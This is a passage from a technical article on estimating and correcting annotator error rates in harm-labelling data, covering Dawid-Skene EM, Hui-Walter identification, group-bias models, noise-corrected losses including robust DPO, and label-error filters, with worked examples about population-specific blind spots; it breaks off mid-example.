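The best estimates of *π*, *sⱼ* and *fⱼ* are the values that make the observed labels most probable. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates them by starting with a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote, and then repeating two steps. It calculates the values by counting, using the current guess in place of the true labels, and then updates the guess by using those values to work out how likely each comment is to be harmful.

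The E-step applies Bayes' rule to find the probability that each comment is harmful:

*qᵢ* = *π* *aᵢ* / [*π* *aᵢ* + (1 − *π*) *bᵢ*]

The M-step then counts, treating a comment with *qᵢ* = 0.7 as 0.7 of a harmful comment and 0.3 of a harmless one:

*π* = the average of *qᵢ*

*sⱼ* = sum of *qᵢ* over the comments *j* flagged / sum of *qᵢ* over all comments *j* labelled

*fⱼ* = sum of (1 − *qᵢ*) over the comments *j* flagged / sum of (1 − *qᵢ*) over all comments *j* labelled

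Suppose three annotators label 10,000 comments:

| Annotators 1 and 2 | Annotator 3 | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | Flags it | 289 |
| Both flag it | Does not | 51 |
| One flags it | Flags it | 902 |
| One flags it | Does not | 818 |
| Neither flags it | Flags it | 1,009 |
| Neither flags it | Does not | 6,931 |

These counts come from invented annotators whose error rates we know. Of the comments, 2,000 are harmful. Annotators 1 and 2 each catch 40% of those and annotator 3 catches 90%, while all three wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. EM sees only the counts:

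| Estimate | From the majority vote | One round later | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of harm | 12.4% | 12.7% | 20% |
| Sensitivity of annotators 1 and 2 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity of annotator 3 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate of annotator 3 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Probability that a comment is harmful if only annotator 3 flags it | 15% | 21% | 64% |

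Dawid and Skene call EM "slow but sure", and here it takes many rounds to reach the right values. Annotator 3 flags 62% of the comments that annotator 1 flags, while annotator 2 flags only 28% of them. This suggests that annotator 3 recognises harm well, which makes a flag from annotator 3 alone more credible. If the company flags every comment with a probability of harm above 50%, it catches 92% of the harmful comments, compared with 59% under a majority vote, but false alarms rise from 0.7% to 5.2% of harmless comments.

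Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that EM is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum, so a poor starting guess can lead to the wrong answer.

Estimated rates can be useful on real labels. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, applied this model to photographs of animals and vehicles that three people had each labelled. They measured a classifier's calibration using the estimated rates and got results close to those from the dataset's reference labels. But people in different countries rarely disagree about which animal or vehicle a photograph shows.

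For the company, the weakest assumption is class-conditional error. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 catch 96% of insults but only 12% of veiled family threats, as in the earlier example, while annotator 3 catches 90% of both. Insults make up 15% of comments and veiled threats 5%, and all three annotators have a false-positive rate of 0.05. Annotators 1 and 2 each have an average sensitivity of 0.75, so when both call a comment harmless, the model treats this as strong evidence. Even with the correct average rates, the model estimates a 24% chance that a comment flagged only by annotator 3 is harmful, when the true chance is 49%.

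Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) argue in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that the Dawid-Skene model fails to reproduce patterns in real rating data. Their model adds effects for each item's difficulty, for how well it separates good annotators from poor ones, and for guessing. This helps when some comments are hard for everyone. But a veiled family threat is hard for population A and easy for population B, so the company would need error rates that depend on both the kind of comment and the population.

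### Two populations and two sets of comments

The company may care more about the error rates of whole populations than about those of individual annotators. If one annotator from A and one from B label every comment, there are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two false-positive rates and the prevalence of harm), but the data provide only three independent numbers: how often A flags a comment, how often B does, and how often both do.

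Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this problem for medical tests by giving the same two tests to two groups of patients. The second group adds three observed numbers but only one unknown, the disease's prevalence in that group, for a total of six observed numbers and six unknowns. The method assumes that the two tests err independently given the patient's true state, that each test has the same error rates in both groups, and that the disease's prevalence differs between the groups.

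The company could use a random sample of comments and a set that readers had reported:

| | Random comments | Reported comments |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| B flags | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Both flag | 0.112 | 0.326 |

Let *μ₁* and *μ₂* be the prevalence of harm in the two sets, and let *d* be a population's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. For each set *g*,

share flagged by A = *f*_A + *d*_A *μ_g*

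share flagged by B = *f*_B + *d*_B *μ_g*

share flagged by both − (share flagged by A × share flagged by B) = *d*_A *d*_B *μ_g*(1 − *μ_g*)

The last line is the covariance, which measures how much more often A and B flag the same comment than they would by chance. They do so because both are responding to the truth. Its values are

random comments: 0.112 − 0.16 × 0.26 = 0.0704

reported comments: 0.326 − 0.38 × 0.58 = 0.1056

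Write Δ for the difference in prevalence, *μ₂* − *μ₁*. A flags 22 percentage points more of the reported comments than of the random ones, and B flags 32 points more, so

*d*_A Δ = 0.22 and *d*_B Δ = 0.32, which gives *d*_A *d*_B = 0.0704 / Δ²

Putting this into the two covariances gives

*μ₁*(1 − *μ₁*) = Δ² and *μ₂*(1 − *μ₂*) = 1.5Δ²

Subtracting one from the other and dividing by Δ leaves 1 − *μ₁* − *μ₂* = 0.5Δ. Since *μ₂* = *μ₁* + Δ, this means that *μ₁* = 0.5 − 0.75Δ. Then

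*μ₁*(1 − *μ₁*) = 0.25 − 0.5625Δ² = Δ²

so Δ² = 0.16, and Δ is either 0.4 or −0.4. The remaining unknowns follow from the equations for the shares that A and B flag:

| | Δ = 0.4 | Δ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in random comments | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Prevalence in reported comments | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A's sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A's false-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.10 |
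| B's false-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The solution with Δ = −0.4 describes the same data with the names "harmful" and "harmless" swapped. If the company assumes that annotators flag harmful comments more often than harmless ones, only the other solution remains. The company has then learned, without any gold labels, that A misses 40% of harmful comments and B misses 10%.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These estimates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the tests had missed in 362 patients whose disease had been confirmed by growing the bacteria. This is encouraging, because we would expect two skin tests to share errors. Hui and Walter give an X-ray and a blood test as an example of tests whose errors should be independent.

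The company's case is less favourable because readers probably report open abuse more often than veiled threats, so A may have a higher sensitivity in the reported set than in the random one. Hanada and Futami instead use a model's scores to form the two sets, one of low-scoring items and one of high-scoring items. This split could be worse for the company if its model had learned from A's labels, because the high-scoring harmful comments would be the ones A recognises.

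The two prevalences also need to be far apart. With 1,000 comments in each set, the 22-point difference for A has a sampling error of about 4 points either way. If the prevalences were 0.20 and 0.25, the expected difference would be under 3 points and the sampling error over 3 points, so the company couldn't be sure whether the true difference was positive or negative. Hanada and Futami warn that the estimates become unstable when the groups are weakly separated.

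### Group effects in GroupAnno

Many annotators label too few comments for anyone to estimate their individual error rates well. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2022) therefore assumes that annotators in the same demographic group share part of their error. The paper studies three collections of Wikipedia comments, in which about ten annotators judged each comment for personal attacks, aggression or toxicity. Native English speakers called 16.9% of comments toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. The figures were 16.4% for women and 12.1% for men.

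Their model, GroupAnno, splits an annotator's sensitivity into parts:

sensitivity = overall average + effect of each group the annotator belongs to + personal effect

It does the same for specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. For a new annotator who has labelled five comments, the group effects give a reasonable first estimate. GroupAnno also replaces the single prevalence *π* with a classifier that reads the comment and predicts how likely it is to be harmful. EM then estimates the true labels, the error rates and the classifier together.

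The labels depend only on the sum of these parts. Adding 0.1 to a group's effect and subtracting 0.1 from the personal effect of each member leaves every prediction unchanged, so both versions have the same likelihood. In practice, the split between group and personal effects depends on where training starts and when it stops. Liu and colleagues still recovered the group effects fairly closely in simulated data. For example, they estimated a true sensitivity of 0.70 as 0.74 and 0.73 in two tests.

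On the Wikipedia comments, classifiers trained with different methods reached these F1 scores:

| Method | Aggression | Personal attacks | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.951 |
| Individual error rates | 0.957 | 0.960 | 0.957 |
| GroupAnno | 0.961 | 0.968 | 0.962 |

GroupAnno beats the model of individual annotators by 0.004 to 0.008, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap in all three collections. The gain is in the same direction each time, so there may be a small but real benefit.

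The results also changed a lot between versions. In Liu and colleagues' 2021 preprint, majority voting scored only 0.43 to 0.51 on the same three collections, which made GroupAnno's scores of 0.84 to 0.86 look like a large improvement. GroupAnno's advantage over using individual error rates was small in the preprint too, at 0.003 to 0.011.

These scores are weak evidence about blind spots because of how Liu and colleagues made the test labels. They had no gold labels, so they kept only test comments on which more than 80% of the labels agreed and treated the majority label as the truth. This removes most of the comments that divide groups. It also counts a threat as harmless when nearly all the annotators overlook it, a problem shared by any test set labelled by the original pool.

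A smaller test used better labels, but they did not concern harm. Five annotators marked whether remarks in meetings gave or asked for information, and later discussed some of the remarks until they agreed. GroupAnno matched the agreed answer for 82.5% of 430 remarks, and the model of individual annotators matched it for 81.4%, a difference of about five remarks.

### One answer key or several

All these methods assume that every comment has one correct answer for everyone. Anthropologists can check whether a group shares the same set of correct answers by using cultural consensus theory. The theory comes from *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986), which describes a researcher who asks local people about their culture without knowing the right answers or which of them are well informed.

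It describes each person by a competence *D*, the probability that they know the answer to a question. Someone who doesn't know guesses, so on a yes-or-no question they are right with probability *D* + (1 − *D*)/2. Two people who both know the answer always agree, and otherwise they agree half the time:

P(agree) = *D₁D₂* + (1 − *D₁D₂*)/2

This rearranges to 2 × P(agree) − 1 = *D₁D₂*, the same equation as in the example with three annotators. People who agree more with everyone else get a higher competence estimate, and their answers count for more.

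Romney and colleagues cite a study by the anthropologist James Boster, who led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when Boster asked again, which supports treating agreement as a sign of knowledge. Agreement works as a sign of knowledge for manioc because people who know the plants learned the same names. But the same method would give a lower competence score to someone who recognises a threat their neighbours overlook.

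The theory assumes a common truth, independent answers and questions of equal difficulty. If these assumptions hold, a single pattern should explain how often each pair of people agrees. Researchers check this by comparing eigenvalues, which measure how much of the agreement each pattern explains. The first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers an alternative to this comparison.

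Suppose two annotators from A and two from B each know their own population's answer to 80% of the questions. The test's result depends on how often the two populations have opposite answers:

| Comments with opposite answers | Agreement within a population | Agreement between populations | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 2.56 | 0 |
| 5% | 82% | 79% | 2.43 | 0.13 |
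| 40% | 82% | 56% | 1.54 | 1.02 |

The test easily detects two populations that disagree about 40% of comments. If they disagree only about veiled family threats, which make up 5% of comments, the first eigenvalue is 19 times the second and the data appear to support a single answer key. Running the test only on comments about families would probably reveal the difference, but the company would have to think of checking those comments separately.

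If the populations gave opposite answers on more than half of the comments, they would agree less often than by chance. Romney and colleagues treat such negative correlations as a sign that people don't share common knowledge and that the model doesn't apply.

In this theory, the correct answer is whatever the culture considers correct. This suits a company that wants to know a community's view of harm. But a community that overlooks a danger can still have one clear answer key and highly competent members, all of whom are wrong about the danger.

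### Which class to call "harmful"

EM and the Hui-Walter method sort comments into two latent classes, which are inferred from the labels rather than observed. Neither method determines which class is the harmful one. As the two solutions above show, swapping the class names and exchanging each population's sensitivity with its false-positive rate doesn't change how well the model fits the data. The company usually chooses between the solutions by assuming that at least one annotator flags harmful comments more often than harmless ones. Starting EM from a majority vote tends to make the same choice implicitly.

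The assumption is reasonable for most comments but can fail where a population is prejudiced. Suppose C's annotators object to friendly posts about gay couples and see nothing wrong with abuse of them, while A's annotators do the opposite. The covariance between their labels, *d*_A *d*_C *μ*(1 − *μ*), is then negative. One of the two populations must therefore be worse than chance on this topic, flagging harmless posts more often than harmful ones, but the labels can't show which. The company has to decide which population is reliable, and that is a moral judgement that no algorithm can derive from the data.

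The two classes may not correspond to harm. If annotators mostly react to rude words, the method may separate rude comments from polite ones. The remark about the brothers would then fall into the polite class, and the method would estimate a higher false-positive rate for an annotator who flags it.

### Annotators who make the same mistakes

The Dawid-Skene model attributes all agreement beyond chance to the truth, so it overrates people who make the same mistakes.

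In an extreme case, the company hires two annotators from A who always give the same label, and one from B. They label the random comments from the earlier example. EM can fit their labels perfectly by taking A's shared answer as the truth:

| | Real value | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of harm | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity of A's annotators | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| False-positive rate of A's annotators | 0.05 | 0 |
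| Sensitivity of B's annotator | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False-positive rate of B's annotator | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The model now ranks A's annotators above B's, although A's annotators miss 40% of harmful comments. The model fits the labels exactly, so neither a goodness-of-fit check nor more comments would reveal the problem. Real annotators from the same country don't match one another this closely, but if they tend to miss the same harmful comments, the estimates are biased in the same direction.

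How a company designs its annotation task can also cause correlated mistakes. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, study the halo effect, in which a strong overall impression affects every score a person gives. An annotator who finds a comment crude might also rate it as threatening, and the crude language could lead other annotators to make the same mistake.

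Ito and Kashima also list extensions of the Dawid-Skene model for such cases. One groups similar annotators into communities, and another allows correlations between annotators. The company could also treat A as a single source however many annotators it has, as in the Hui-Walter calculation. This stops A from outvoting B by numbers alone, but it still requires A and B to make mistakes independently of each other.

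### Blind spots that both populations share

Suppose A and B do share a blind spot. A fifth of the truly harmful comments look harmless to both, and their annotators treat these exactly as they treat harmless ones. In the Hui-Walter example, B flags 90% of the harmful comments that look harmful and 10% of the hidden ones, so B's real sensitivity is

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74

The labels would be the same as before:

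| | Hui-Walter estimate | Real value if a fifth of harm is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in random comments | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Prevalence in reported comments | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| A's sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| B's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| A's false-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B's false-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For example, B still flags 0.25 × 0.74 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.26 of the random comments. The share that both populations flag is 0.20 × 0.54 + 0.80 × 0.005 = 0.112, because the hidden comments behave like harmless ones.

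The general proof is short. Let *v* be the share of comments in a set that look harmful to the annotators, and let *a* and *b* be the probabilities of a particular combination of labels for comments that look harmful and comments that look harmless. Then

P(labels) = *v* *a* + (1 − *v*) *b*

Let *h* be the share of truly harmful comments that look harmless. The true prevalence is *v*/(1 − *h*), and an annotator's true sensitivity is (1 − *h*)*s* + *hf*, where *s* and *f* are the rates that the method estimates. But *h* doesn't appear in the probability of the labels, so it is not identified, meaning that even unlimited labels of this kind could not determine it. Adding annotators, or whole populations, with the same blind spot adds factors to the products *a* and *b*, but *h* still doesn't appear in the probability.

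If the hidden share is the same in both sets, at most 40% of the harmful comments can be hidden, because 60% of the reported comments look harmful and prevalence can't exceed 1. B's real sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.90, and A's from 0.38 to 0.60.

The same argument applies to harmless comments that look harmful to every annotator. If they all mistake a dialect for abuse, the method counts their false alarms as correct.

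A population that recognises the hidden harm can change the labels. Suppose annotators from population D catch 90% of all harmful comments, including the hidden ones, and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. Among comments that look harmless to A and B, D's annotators flag 15% in the random set and 40% in the reported set. A model that takes A and B's shared view as the truth treats these flags as false positives. But it also assumes that D's false-positive rate is the same in both sets, so the jump from 15% to 40% shows that the model is wrong.

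D's annotators may be recognising real threats that A and B overlook, or they may be objecting to a harmless kind of remark that readers often report. Both explanations predict the same labels, so the company would need evidence other than the labels, such as records of whether anyone was attacked, to tell which is correct.

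## Training on labels with known error rates

Suppose the newspaper company trusts its estimates, from its two sets of comments, that annotators from population A flag 60% of harmful comments and 5% of harmless ones. It can use these rates to train a model that comes out, on average, as if every label had been right, even though it can't tell which of A's labels are wrong.

### Correcting a label

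Let *s* be the annotators' sensitivity, *f* their false-positive rate and *μ* the share of comments that are truly harmful. The share they flag is

*m* = *f* + (*s* − *f*) *μ*

which rearranges to *μ* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). A flags 38% of the comments that readers reported, which gives the same true share as the earlier estimate:

(0.38 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.60

The same formula works on a single label *z*, which is 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless":

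corrected label = (*z* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

A "harmful" label from A becomes 0.95/0.55 ≈ 1.73, and a "harmless" label becomes −0.05/0.55 ≈ −0.09. Both values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but on average they equal the true label. A flags a truly harmful comment 60% of the time, so its corrected label averages 0.60 × 1.73 − 0.40 × 0.09 = 1. A flags a truly harmless comment 5% of the time, so the average is 0.05 × 1.73 − 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.

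The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.55 multiplies the variance by 1/0.55², or about 3.3. With 1,000 reported comments, the share that A flags is accurate to within about 3 percentage points, but the corrected share only to within 5.5. The company would need about 3,300 comments to estimate the corrected share to within 3 points. For B, whose rates are 0.90 and 0.10, the correction multiplies the variance by only 1.6.

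When several annotators label the same comment, Hanada and Futami take a weighted average of the corrected labels, with more weight on those with less error. In a random sample where 20% of comments are harmful, their formula would give B's corrected label about two thirds of the weight and A's about one third.

### Backward and forward correction

To train a model, the company has to correct the loss. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to do this for any loss when the error rates depend only on the true label. In effect, the corrected label takes the place of the true one in the formula:

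corrected loss = *z\** × (loss if harmful) + (1 − *z\**) × (loss if harmless)

where *z\** is the corrected label. Because *z\** averages 1 for harmful comments and 0 for harmless ones, the corrected loss has the same average as the ordinary loss on true labels.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this method to more than two classes and called it backward correction, because it works back from the labels towards the truth. They compared it with forward correction, which leaves the labels alone and changes the model's predictions. If the model gives a comment a probability *p* of being harmful, then A should flag it with probability 0.05 + 0.55*p*, and training compares this number with A's actual label. With log loss, the three options are:

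| A's label | Ordinary loss | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −log *p* | −1.73 log *p* + 0.73 log(1 − *p*) | −log(0.05 + 0.55*p*) |
| Harmless | −log(1 − *p*) | 0.09 log *p* − 1.09 log(1 − *p*) | −log(0.95 − 0.55*p*) |

Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both corrections produce the same model as true labels would. With limited data, they can fail in different ways. The backward loss has no lower limit. For a comment labelled harmful, it is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and −3.3 at *p* = 0.99, and it keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. A large network that memorises individual comments can therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain that every comment A flagged is harmful. Hanada and Futami avoid this by keeping predictions away from 0 and 1.

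The forward loss can't go below zero, but a network can still memorise the labels. *Label Noise* (2023) points out that known error rates imply a minimum loss that no model can beat without memorising labels. For the reported comments it is about 0.48, because even someone who knew the truth about every comment couldn't predict A's mistakes. A network that memorised every label could reach 0.23. *Label Noise* therefore proposes putting a lower bound on the loss during training.

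Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on film reviews, using the same error rates as in the company's example. They changed 5% of the negative labels to positive and 40% of the positive labels to negative, then measured accuracy on reviews with the original labels:

| Training | Simple network | Network that reads words in order |
|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Added errors, no correction | 58.1% | 71.4% |
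| Backward correction, true rates | 82.1% | 83.6% |
| Forward correction, true rates | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Backward correction, estimated rates | 77.0% | 82.3% |
| Forward correction, estimated rates | 73.0% | 84.2% |

The corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with error rates estimated from the faulty labels. They helped much less when only 10% of the positive labels were wrong, because accuracy without correction was already 85.0% and 86.8%.

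Much of the damage probably comes from the threshold. An uncorrected model learns the share of "positive" labels, 0.05 + 0.55*p*, which exceeds 0.5 only when *p* is above 0.82. The newspaper company's removal threshold of 0.7 would remove nothing, because a model that had learned A's labels perfectly would never give a score above 0.60. The company could fix this without changing the training by lowering the threshold to 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.7 ≈ 0.44.

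### Corrections for preference training

The same algebra applies to comparisons between two chatbot replies. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded choice is the reverse of the correct one with a known probability *ε*, which must be below 0.5. Their corrected loss is

[(1 − *ε*) × loss(recorded choice) − *ε* × loss(reversed choice)] / (1 − 2*ε*)

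This is the corrected loss for labels with a sensitivity of 1 − *ε* and a false-positive rate of *ε*. It has been applied to direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the same formula works for training a reward model.

Their theory implies that if a fraction *ε* of the comparisons are reversed, training needs about 1/(1 − 2*ε*)² times as many comparisons as it would if all of them were correct. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% are reversed, 4 times if 25% are, and 25 times if 40% are.

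Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews. A separate sentiment model decided which of two reviews was better, and they then reversed 40% of the choices at random. They compared their correction with label smoothing, a common remedy that adds the reversed loss where theirs subtracts it and so makes the model less sure of every preference. The sentiment model scored the resulting reviews from 0 to 1:

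| Training method | Uncorrected | Label smoothing | Corrected | No reversed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

They also trained Llama 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, assuming that 10% were reversed, and measured how often its replies beat the ones annotators had chosen. The version corrected for reversed labels improved on the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing. These gains are in overall quality and may or may not include fewer harmful replies.

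Random reversals move every preference closer to an even split, so the correction moves it further away. If the disagreement is systematic, this makes the bias worse. In the earlier example, 17% of a pool made up mostly of A's annotators preferred the cautious reply to the careless one. If the company assumed that 10% of choices were reversed at random, it would correct this share to (0.17 − 0.10)/0.80 ≈ 0.09. The reward model would then favour the careless reply even more strongly.

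### Why the correction does not repair a blind spot

The corrected label uses one sensitivity for all harmful comments. Suppose A's figure of 0.60 is an average of 95% for familiar harms and 10% for unfamiliar ones such as veiled family threats. The correction is then right on average and wrong for both kinds:

| Truly harmful comments | Share of all harmful comments | Share that A flags | Average corrected label |
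|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 59% | 0.95 | 1.64 |
| Unfamiliar | 41% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Both kinds together | 100% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The correction gives all the extra weight to the familiar harms, which A's labels already showed clearly. It lowers the unfamiliar harms from 0.10 to 0.09, so they look slightly safer than before. At these error rates, the same happens to any type of comment that fewer than 11% of A's annotators flag.

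A good result on the whole dataset wouldn't reveal the problem, because the corrected labels give the right overall share of harmful comments.

The company could use a separate sensitivity for the unfamiliar harms. With a sensitivity of 0.10 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a "harmful" label would become 19 and a "harmless" one −1, so the labels for these harms would correctly average 1. But their variance would be 400 times that of the raw labels, and three labels from B would be far more useful than hundreds from A. The company would also have to know which comments might be veiled threats and how often A misses them, which requires a causal model of why A's annotators overlook some comments.

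The overall rates can be wrong too, because the method that produced them can't detect harms that A and B both overlook.

### Error rates that depend on whom a comment targets

A developer can use separate rates where it knows which group each comment is about. Suppose A's annotators flag 85% of abuse aimed at men and 35% of abuse aimed at women, with a false-positive rate of 0.05 for both. If half of the abuse targets each group, the average sensitivity is again 0.60:

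| Target of the abuse | Average corrected label, one sensitivity for everyone | Average corrected label, separate sensitivities | Increase in variance with separate sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.6 times |
| Women | 0.55 | 1.00 | 11 times |

Using separate error rates removes the bias, but the corrected labels for abuse of women are much less precise, so the company would need more labels for those comments.

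Testing a filter's fairness against the original labels would not reveal the difference. A filter that removed exactly the comments A flags would seem to catch all the abuse of both groups, but would actually catch 85% of it for one group and 35% for the other.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) uses an invented example to show that a fairness requirement can make a model worse. Applied to harm labels, the example has correct labels for all the comments about one group, but annotators label 70% of the harmless comments about another group as harmful. A perfect classifier catches every comment labelled harmful in the first group but only 59% of those in the second, because the other 41% are harmless comments labelled harmful by mistake. A developer who required equal rates would therefore reject it. The best classifier that meets the requirement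 catches 50% in each group, and its accuracy for the first group falls from 100% to 50%. In a second example, a classifier appears to catch 50% of the positive cases in both groups but actually catches 67% in one and 50% in the other.

Wang, Liu and Levy correct both the loss and the fairness requirement with separate error rates for each group, and offer a second method for developers who don't know the rates. They report that this improved accuracy and fairness on real datasets, where ignoring the errors sometimes produced classifiers that couldn't tell the classes apart.

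A separate sensitivity for each group can still hide differences within it, for example between open insults to women and veiled threats against them.

### Calibration against unreliable labels

A developer may want to correct the scores of a model it has already trained. The usual calibration check sorts comments into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its comments labelled harmful. Suppose the company's reported comments all score about 0.38. A flags 38% of them, so the model looks well calibrated against A's labels. But the corrected share is 60%, so the scores are 22 points too low.

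Hanada and Futami replace the ordinary labels in this check with corrected ones. They also recalibrate models by replacing each score with the average corrected label in its bin. To test this, they took four datasets about people's incomes, credit, mortgages and medical care, and simulated between two and four annotators who made random mistakes at fixed rates. Their method estimated the rates from the simulated labels alone. They then measured the average gap between scores and the true frequencies:

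| Dataset | Original model | Recalibrated to raw labels | Recalibrated to corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.6 points | 9.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Credit default | 8.4 points | 9.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Mortgages | 6.4 points | 11.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Medical care | 10.7 points | 10.6 points | 2.4 points |

Recalibrating to the raw labels made three of the four models worse, while recalibrating to the corrected labels improved all four. A different method, which adjusts all scores with a single parameter, made the medical model slightly worse even with corrected labels.

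These simulated annotators made exactly the kind of mistakes that the method assumes. Real people had labelled the photographs of animals and vehicles. On those photographs, recalibrating to the raw votes brought the model closer to the votes but further from the reference labels. Using corrected labels had the opposite effect.

The method's main assumption, that annotators' error rates don't vary with the model's score, may not hold for harm labels. A model that learned from A will give low scores to harms unfamiliar to A, so A's sensitivity will be lowest among low-scoring comments. Suppose 20% of the comments in the lowest bin are harmful, all in unfamiliar ways. If A flags 10% of these and 5% of the harmless comments, it flags 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 6% of the bin. Correcting this figure with A's overall error rates gives an estimate that (0.06 − 0.05)/0.55, or about 2%, of the comments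 are harmful. The company would conclude that the model's low scores were accurate in the bin where it misses the most harm.

### Finding and removing suspect labels

Other methods try to find the individual labels that are wrong. Most train a model on part of the data and look for labels in the rest to which the model assigns low probability. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) ranks labels by the model's loss on them. Confident learning uses the model's predicted probabilities to estimate how often each true class receives each label, then selects the labels most likely to be wrong.

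Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023), in *AQuA*, compared confident learning with three other methods on 17 datasets, one of them a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech. AUM tracks how strongly a model favours each label over the alternatives during training. CINCER looks for labels that conflict with the model and finds similar examples to explain its suspicion. SimiFeat compares each label with those of the most similar items. Goswami and colleagues removed the suspect labels, trained new classifiers on the rest and measured their F1, here multiplied by 100. The rows show the original hate speech labels and three of the four kinds of error that they added:

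| Errors added | No removal | Confident learning | AUM | CINCER | SimiFeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 77.1 | 76.8 |
| Same rate for every tweet | 71.3 | 53.8 | 72.4 | 74.2 | 73.2 |
| Class-conditional | 77.7 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 70.6 | 67.4 |
| Item-dependent | 68.5 | 71.5 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 63.1 |

Confident learning did badly in three of the four rows, and every method lowered the score when the added errors were class-conditional. Differences of a few points may be chance, since the classifiers did better with class-conditional errors than with the original labels when no labels were removed. The test labels came from the same dataset, so if its annotators shared a blind spot, removing correct labels could have raised the score.

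Human labelling mistakes are harder to detect than artificial ones. Chong and colleagues added both kinds to a dataset of tweets labelled for parts of speech. Randomly changed labels stood out because they had a high loss, but the losses for human mistakes overlapped with those for correct labels. People tend to make the same mistakes on similar texts, so a model can learn the mistakes as if they were rules. As the number of human mistakes grew, the model's measured accuracy rose on a test set that contained them but fell on a clean one.

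Many labels flagged as likely errors turn out to be right. Chong and colleagues had people recheck 1,310 labels that confident learning had flagged in a set of film reviews. For 769 of them (59%), at least three of the five checkers agreed with the original label.

### Language models as checkers

General-purpose language models can check labels without training on the dataset. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) combined four models and four prompts to check whether texts matched their sources. When the combined models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, experts agreed with the models over two thirds of the time. Removing or reversing the suspect labels improved a model trained on the data by up to 4%. It is usually easier to settle whether a text matches its source than whether a remark is harmful, so the models' confidence may be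 less reliable for harm labels.

In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate labelling mistakes from differences of opinion. They showed a language model several labelled examples, then asked it to label one of them again. If the model gives a different label, the one it was shown is probably unreasonable by the model's standards. On datasets about emotions and morality, the models repeated different annotators' labels at similar rates, even when the annotators often disagreed. They were less likely to repeat labels that combined several annotators' answers.

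The method did less well with harm. Chochlakis and colleagues used a dataset of reclaimed slurs for LGBTQ people, in which each text has two labels, one assuming that a member of the group wrote it and one assuming that an outsider did. Given examples, the more capable models could learn that a slur was harmless when a member of the group used it. But all the models tended to reproduce the outsider labels better, and Chochlakis and colleagues urge "*immense* caution" in sensitive settings. The test had only 84 items. The best models were from 2024, and current ones may do better.

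### How a filter can delete correct minority labels

Like the method of Min and colleagues, these filters can flag B's correct labels as errors, because they treat unexpected labels as suspect. If a model trained on the company's original pool gives the remark about the brothers a score of 0.17, the loss is 1.77 for a "harmful" label and 0.19 for a "harmless" one. A filter that ranks labels by loss would therefore flag the "harmful" labels first, even though they came from the people who recognised the threat.

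Suppose the company has 1,000 labels for such threats, 900 from A and 100 from B, and deletes every label to which the model gave a probability below 0.2:

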